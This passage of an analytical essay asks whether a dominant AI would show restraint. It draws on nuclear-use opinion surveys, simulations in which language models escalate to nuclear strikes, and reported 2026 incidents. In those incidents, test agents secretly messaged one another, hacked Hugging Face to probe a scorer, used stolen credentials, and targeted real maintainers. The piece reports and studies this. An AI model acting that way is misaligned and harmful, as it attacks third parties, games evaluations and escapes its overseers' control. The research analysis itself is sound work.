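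In 2015 two of the three researchers, Sagan and Valentino, asked about a harder case, designed to resemble Truman's choice in 1945 (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). A representative sample of Americans read about a fictional war that Iran had started. The war had already killed more than 10,000 American troops (War on the Rocks, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*). The president could continue a ground invasion that would kill another 20,000, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. The city was Mashhad, and the story described the killing of civilians as deliberate (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*).

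About 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. When another group read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 percent preferred the strike. The eleven-point difference roughly measures how much people objected to nuclear weapons themselves, and it is small compared with the share of each group willing to bomb a city.

Raising the civilian deaths to 2 million made little difference to whether people would approve of a nuclear strike. The Harvard Crimson (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that almost 60 percent still approved. People may support a president's decision that they would not have made themselves, but their approval is what matters to a president who is worried about the next election. A Stanford News article gives its conclusion in its title, *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear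 weapons*.

In a later experiment, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*) varied what Americans stood to gain from a nuclear strike. They gave versions of the Iran story to 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024. In some versions, continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 Americans. Others mentioned no troop deaths, only political tension and public opposition. In nearly all versions, a nuclear strike would prevent any further American deaths. The United States would eventually win the war with or without the strike.

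| Survey | Strike on the Iranian city | Expected American deaths if the ground war continues | Share preferring the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino, 2015 | Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 20,000 | 67% |
| Sagan and Valentino, 2015 | Nuclear, 100,000 killed | 20,000 | 56% |
| Slovic and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear, 100,000 killed | Not mentioned | 13.8% |
| Slovic and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear, 100,000 killed | 40,000 | 50% |
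| Slovic and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear, 2 million killed | Not mentioned | 14.8% |
| Slovic and colleagues, 2024 | Nuclear, 2 million killed | 40,000 | 35.9% |

More than 20 percent of people preferred a nuclear strike even when only 100 American lives were at stake. Until the expected American deaths reached 8,000, people supported a strike that would kill 2 million about as much as one that would kill 100,000. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Some people did weigh the foreign deaths against the American lives saved. One wrote that losing 100,000 foreigners to save 40,000 Americans was acceptable, but losing 2 million was not.

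Support for a strike also varied greatly with personal outlook. Slovic and colleagues chose eight attitudes that they took to reflect a taste for punishment, such as support for the death penalty, and counted how many each person held. People who held five or more were almost five times as likely to prefer a strike as those who held one or none. Republicans supported the strikes more than Democrats did, mostly because they held more of these attitudes. So a president's restraint may depend partly on which voters he answers to.

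The options offered also affected the answers. Later in the survey, everyone could choose the ground war or either of the two nuclear strikes. Adding the less deadly strike increased overall support for using nuclear weapons among people who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million. Among people who had first seen the less deadly strike, total support barely changed, going from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. An adviser, human or machine, could therefore make a terrible plan more acceptable by presenting a worse one first.

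### Criticisms of the surveys

The levels of support are not very reliable. Slovic and colleagues found 50 percent support with 40,000 American lives at stake, which is less than Sagan and Valentino found with 20,000. Slovic and colleagues used a different sample, a paid online panel of mostly well-educated people with about equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Opinion may also have changed in nine years. The finding that support rises with the expected benefit is more reliable, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups within the same survey.

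Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key question from the 2015 survey with variations. They concluded that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians, and that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in a real case. Carpenter told UMass Amherst that with the right phrasing or story "you can get people to say almost anything", so they had tried to make the question as neutral as possible. Sagan and Valentino restated their original results in a reply to critics, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*

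Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, in *Breaking Bad?*, raise the possibility that the surveys themselves weaken people's respect for the laws of war. A story in which generals calmly offer the president a massacre as one of two options may suggest to readers that a massacre is legitimate.

This would be less of a problem if the stories included the arguments people would hear in a real crisis. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the stories leave out real political stakes, and based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 campaign. Washington Monthly points out that foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real nuclear strike, whereas the fictional Joint Chiefs in Sagan's experiments gave no opinion. If so, the public might be a better check than the surveys suggest, but only because other people would be checking the president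 first.

Goddard and Larkin, in *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), accept that this research has produced impressive though contested evidence that norms do little to shape public attitudes. But they argue that its theory is flawed in ways that make it a poor guide to why states have not used nuclear weapons. At the least, a norm could be weak among the public but strong among the few officials who would have to give the order.

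Foreign opinion may also be a weaker check than American officials once believed. Schwartz (2024) quotes NSC-68's prediction that doubts about the justice of an attack would be more common abroad than at home. He later described in Lawfare how he had tested the idea behind this prediction in the United States and India, using scenarios that differed only in which country used nuclear weapons. Between 37 and 54 percent of people supported the attack, and they were no less supportive when an ally or partner carried it out than when their own government did. As during the atomic monopoly, none of the targets had nuclear weapons.

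### If restraint depends on what an attack would gain

The surveys suggest that public pressure for restraint weakens as an attack becomes more useful. Between 1945 and 1949, an attack on the Soviet Union would not have saved American soldiers in an ongoing war, and it would probably have started the war it was meant to prevent. The closest comparison is the version of the Iran story that mentions no troop deaths, in which about one person in seven favoured an attack. Even that version described a war already under way, so support for a peacetime attack might have been lower still. The American public would probably have restrained Truman, but it never faced a situation in which restraint seemed likely to lead to heavy losses.

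An AI that learned its values from human judgements could learn this pattern too. It might refuse to harm people when the benefit looked small and agree when it looked large enough. Such an AI would seem restrained as long as harming people offered little benefit. Developers who want an AI to refuse regardless of the benefit have to aim for a firmer commitment than most people in these surveys showed.

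The surveys also covered only Americans. The Iranian civilians of Mashhad had no say in the scenario, and many respondents were willing to sacrifice large numbers of them to protect American troops. Accountability tends to protect the people who can punish the decision-maker. An AI that answered to one company or one country might treat the people there well and still be willing to sacrifice everyone else.

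Press and colleagues found that opponents of nuclear use worried mainly that other states would follow the American example and use nuclear weapons in return. An AI with a complete advantage, having disarmed everyone else, would have no such state to fear.

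## How language models behave in simulated crises and real incidents

Researchers can put a language model in a president's place in a simulated crisis and repeat the crisis as often as they like. In 2026, AI agents also broke rules and attacked real organisations outside any simulation. Both kinds of evidence are directly about AI, unlike the record of American conduct, but none of these systems had anything like a decisive strategic advantage.

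### The early simulations

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cited the report and warned that officials might come to carry out a model's advice with little thought, which would in effect leave the model in charge. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a later study of simulated nuclear crises, summarises the 2024 paper's finding that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Those models are now long out of date.

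In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts. Both groups played American officials advising the president in a fictional 2026 crisis with China. They had to protect American service members, limit damage to a group of warships and avoid making the crisis worse. In the first of two moves, they recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon.

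Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices also depended heavily on the scenario's wording, and they did not respond sensibly to differences between opponents. The experts also knew that the war was imaginary, so the lack of real stakes cannot by itself explain the difference. The comparison suggests that a model can be trained on a great deal of cautious officials' writing without becoming as cautious as they are.

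### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne used three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. They had 30 options, described in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright.

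By Payne's count, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. His count may be slightly too high, because he treated every option above a certain level as nuclear use, and two of those options are threats to destroy cities, not strikes.

| Model | Crossed Payne's line for nuclear use | Threatened cities or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
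|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. The model had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of smaller nuclear strikes in the other.

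Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

### Restraint that gave way

GPT-5.2 is the most interesting of the three models because it often held back. In games without a deadline, it crossed Payne's line for nuclear use only once in six appearances, counting the game against its own copy as two. The game against its copy lasted all 40 turns, and neither side did more than hint at nuclear weapons, although one slowly lost territory throughout.

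GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in all eight games that had a deadline. In one of them, it mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes just before time ran out. It described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", so it kept some of its earlier caution, but only in its choice of targets.

Payne suggests that this caution came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people judge helpful and harmless. He thinks this training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute refusal to escalate, though he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

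The deadline may not have been the only cause of the change. Games with deadlines also had different stories, some of them much more frightening, and Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Either way, GPT-5.2 held back when restraint meant losing slowly and stopped holding back when it meant certain defeat. In the Iran surveys, Americans' support for a nuclear strike rose in a similar way as the consequences of restraint got worse.

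There may be a firmer limit near the top of the scale. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in 14 games each. But that is a small sample, and Laplace's rule would still give each model about a 6 percent chance of doing so in its next game.

### How far the game pushed the players

The instructions encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, a player was warned that its government could be overthrown and advised that "all options must be considered". A third scenario included the claim that backing down would drive allies away.

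The scoring also encouraged escalation. A threat to destroy cities gained little territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so players who wanted such threats to work had a reason to use one. We therefore can't infer from Payne's rates of nuclear use how often these models would recommend nuclear weapons in a calmer setting. But the scoring cannot have forced their choices, because GPT-5.2 held back under the same rules when it had no deadline.

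In every game between a rising power and a declining one, Payne found a model reasoning that it should act before the balance shifted. Russell and the Bikini board had reasoned similarly. The models may not have come up with the idea themselves, since Claude mentioned being told that the opportunity might not come again. Still, they readily took up the argument for preventive action when the scenario suggested it.

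### No simulated monopoly

None of these three studies gave one side a nuclear monopoly like the one the United States held from 1945 to 1949. The closest match is the starting position in Payne's games, where one side had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. The balance of divisions is not far from that in Europe in 1948, but the Soviet Union had no warheads then, and 347 are easily enough to devastate a country.

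A more lopsided position may have arisen during play, because fighting destroyed weapons. Near the end of one game, Gemini described its own nuclear superiority as 95 percent and predicted that GPT-5.2 would be too afraid to use nuclear weapons. On that same turn GPT-5.2, which was weaker and about to lose, ordered nuclear strikes. Its strikes show what a model can do in desperation, so they don't address the concern about a dominant AI, which is what it might do when it is safe.

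Researchers could run a much closer test by giving one model the only nuclear weapons, leaving out the deadline and the provocation, and varying the chance that an attack would succeed. A model that held back at 5 percent and attacked at 95 percent would have held back for lack of opportunity. Researchers could then offer it a bloodless takeover, as in Bostrom's push-button case, to see whether it objected to ruling people or only to killing them. The experiment could vary separately the two reasons for restraint that NSC-68 gave together, doubt that an attack would succeed and moral objection to it.

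Even in a good simulation, a model trained to follow instructions may only be playing the role it was given. The briefing for one of Payne's leaders described him as unpredictable, cunning and ambitious, with a high tolerance for risk, and Gemini then wrote about its own unpredictability as a strategic tool. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style. This shows that the models differ from one another, but not that any of them would act the same way outside a role.

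We also cannot tell which way the lack of real stakes distorts the results. A model might escalate freely because it treats the scenario as fiction, or behave unusually well because it treats the scenario as a safety test.

The models' training texts also cover the American monopoly, so a model that held back in a simulated 1947 might only be imitating Truman. Treating its restraint as independent evidence would then count Truman's twice. Payne argues that if Cold War history had steered his models, they would have managed their crises carefully, as the real governments did. But he also notes that much Cold War strategic writing treats small nuclear weapons as usable, so those texts could have pushed the models towards nuclear use as easily as away from it.

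### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into practice software by using one particular flaw. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private records and code.

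METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote while reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

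The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the secret answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

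Many agents knew that they were breaking the rules. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one of them wrote. METR found that some agents questioned whether the attack was ethical, but that these doubts very rarely changed what they did.

The attack is also relevant to Bostrom's coordination problem, because the agents seem to have seen little threat in one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. One agent wrote "Sacrifice rational" after concluding that its own prospects were probably poor anyway, although it still had a large budget left.

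The agents developed something like internal checks. They could ask others to wait, or veto a plan. These rules mostly protected the agents' work from one another, and sometimes failed to do even that. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. In these few days at least, copies of the same model behaved more like willing colleagues than like the suspicious conspirators Bostrom describes.

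### Who refused

About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, but we can't count them all as refusals. METR looked at the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been using the message board for at least four hours before it began. Over 90 percent of them joined, so at most about 50 could have declined. The other 450 or so non-participants were outside this group, and many may have finished before the attack or arrived too late to take part.

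METR describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and clearly refused to take part. Another worried that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's running machines, and did not do so, but kept using stolen credentials. In a third case, an agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but ethical objections stopped the plan.

The second and third cases resemble GPT-5.2's limits on its nuclear targets. The agents had scruples about destroying things and manipulating a person, but they still got into somebody else's computers. If that pattern held in a much more powerful AI, it might refuse a violent takeover but accept a bloodless one. Two cases are far too few to establish the pattern, but it is worth testing for.

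The figure of over 90 percent also exaggerates how willing an ordinary agent would be to join, because these agents had already broken their isolation and spent hours among others looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, and less than 4 percent of them took part in the attack. But that figure understates willingness, because most of the others never found the message board and so never had to decide.

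It is safer to treat the attack as evidence about two models in one unusual situation than as 700 independent pieces of evidence. Nearly all 700 attackers were copies of one model, and they influenced one another. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to work with other agents in some situations, which could explain part of what happened.

METR's account also has weaknesses. Its investigators had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, though some of the attackers ran on that same model. They found that the model often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing, which might make their account too charitable to the agents.

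### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month. It found that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

According to Scientific American, the runs involved seven models. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it. Agents also sent malicious files to people and left accounts that later agents could use. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped.

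In its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute says the attempts were unsuccessful and, as far as it knows, did no real-world harm. It is also unsure how far the model realised that it was acting against real people, so these tests are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face attack about what an AI will do when it knows it is crossing a line.

In the British tests, 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 percent, went wrong. The other 112 aren't necessarily examples of restraint, and neither are the agents that never joined the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that solved the problem quickly, or got stuck before it thought of involving outsiders, had no temptation to resist. Still, the tests have an advantage over most reports of AI misbehaviour, because the institute reported the total number of runs, not only the ones that went wrong.

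The concentration of these actions in one model also suggests that models differ, though how strongly depends on how many of the runs used Mythos 5. Payne's three models differed greatly too. Kennedy and Johnson differed over attacking China, and which model has the advantage may matter at least as much as which president had it.

### Overstepping for the sake of a task

Nothing in these incidents looks like a bid for lasting power. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a growing number of cases in which models took unsanctioned actions while trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and the system labeled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it.

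The agents' later conduct supports the same conclusion. One of the leading organisers hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to others and made little effort to keep running. An actor that wanted to rule would have cared much more about keeping its access and surviving to use it.

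But these agents were still seeking power on a small scale, since they tried to gain control to serve their goals. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 showed a broader interest in shared computers or credentials. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and hoped that more access would turn up something useful. Supporters of the instrumental convergence thesis would expect this.

A habit of overstepping to complete tasks could be enough to make an AI take over the world, if its task were large enough and control of the world were the easiest way to complete it. These agents had a trivial task and limited means, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its own systems after 13 July, the end of the period METR examined.

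### Direct evidence against a distant analogy

The United States had a far larger advantage than any AI system has had so far. Truman's government could have killed millions of people, while the agents in July could read private files. If restraint depends mostly on how much there is to gain, the agents' behavior is weak evidence about how a dominant AI would act. But the United States of 1949 could not have taken what it stood to gain without unacceptable losses either, so its position was not much closer to that of an AI with a complete advantage.

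Language models are plainly a better guide than the American government to the kind of actor a future AI would be, because developers will probably build future systems partly by methods like those that produced these models. Evidence from machines can also change the odds between G, a cause of restraint in any capable agent, and N, a cause found only in human governments, which the American case couldn't do. Hundreds of agents knowingly broke into a company's computers over a test score. If a general cause of restraint exists, it was too weak to stop them.

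Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. The earlier example gave a dominant AI a 0.52 chance of holding back. If we allow for how unpromising an attack looked in 1949, the American case raises that by about half a percentage point. Now suppose an incident like the one at Hugging Face had a 0.7 probability if later AI systems would hold back, and 0.8 if they would not. Even that very weak connection lowers the chance of restraint from 0.52 to about 0.49. If the 0.7 were 0.5 instead, the chance would fall to about 0.40.

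One could reasonably consider the connection even weaker, because the July agents faced impossible tasks, mostly came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and ran without some of the usual safeguards. Developers can also learn from the incidents and train later models differently. Someone who expects later systems to have little in common with these agents should consider the two probabilities nearly equal.

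The incidents are mildly reassuring in one way. An AI patiently waiting for a chance to take over, like the aggressive state in Patell and Guest's model, would have had good reason to avoid taking part in a reckless attack that its developers were likely to discover. So the attack is some evidence that these models were not following such a hidden plan, though it is also evidence that their scruples were weak.

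By the same reasoning, a clean record would be hard to interpret. If the next generation of models took no unsanctioned actions in similar tests, they might have a real aversion to taking what isn't theirs, or they might only have learned to avoid such actions when someone could notice.
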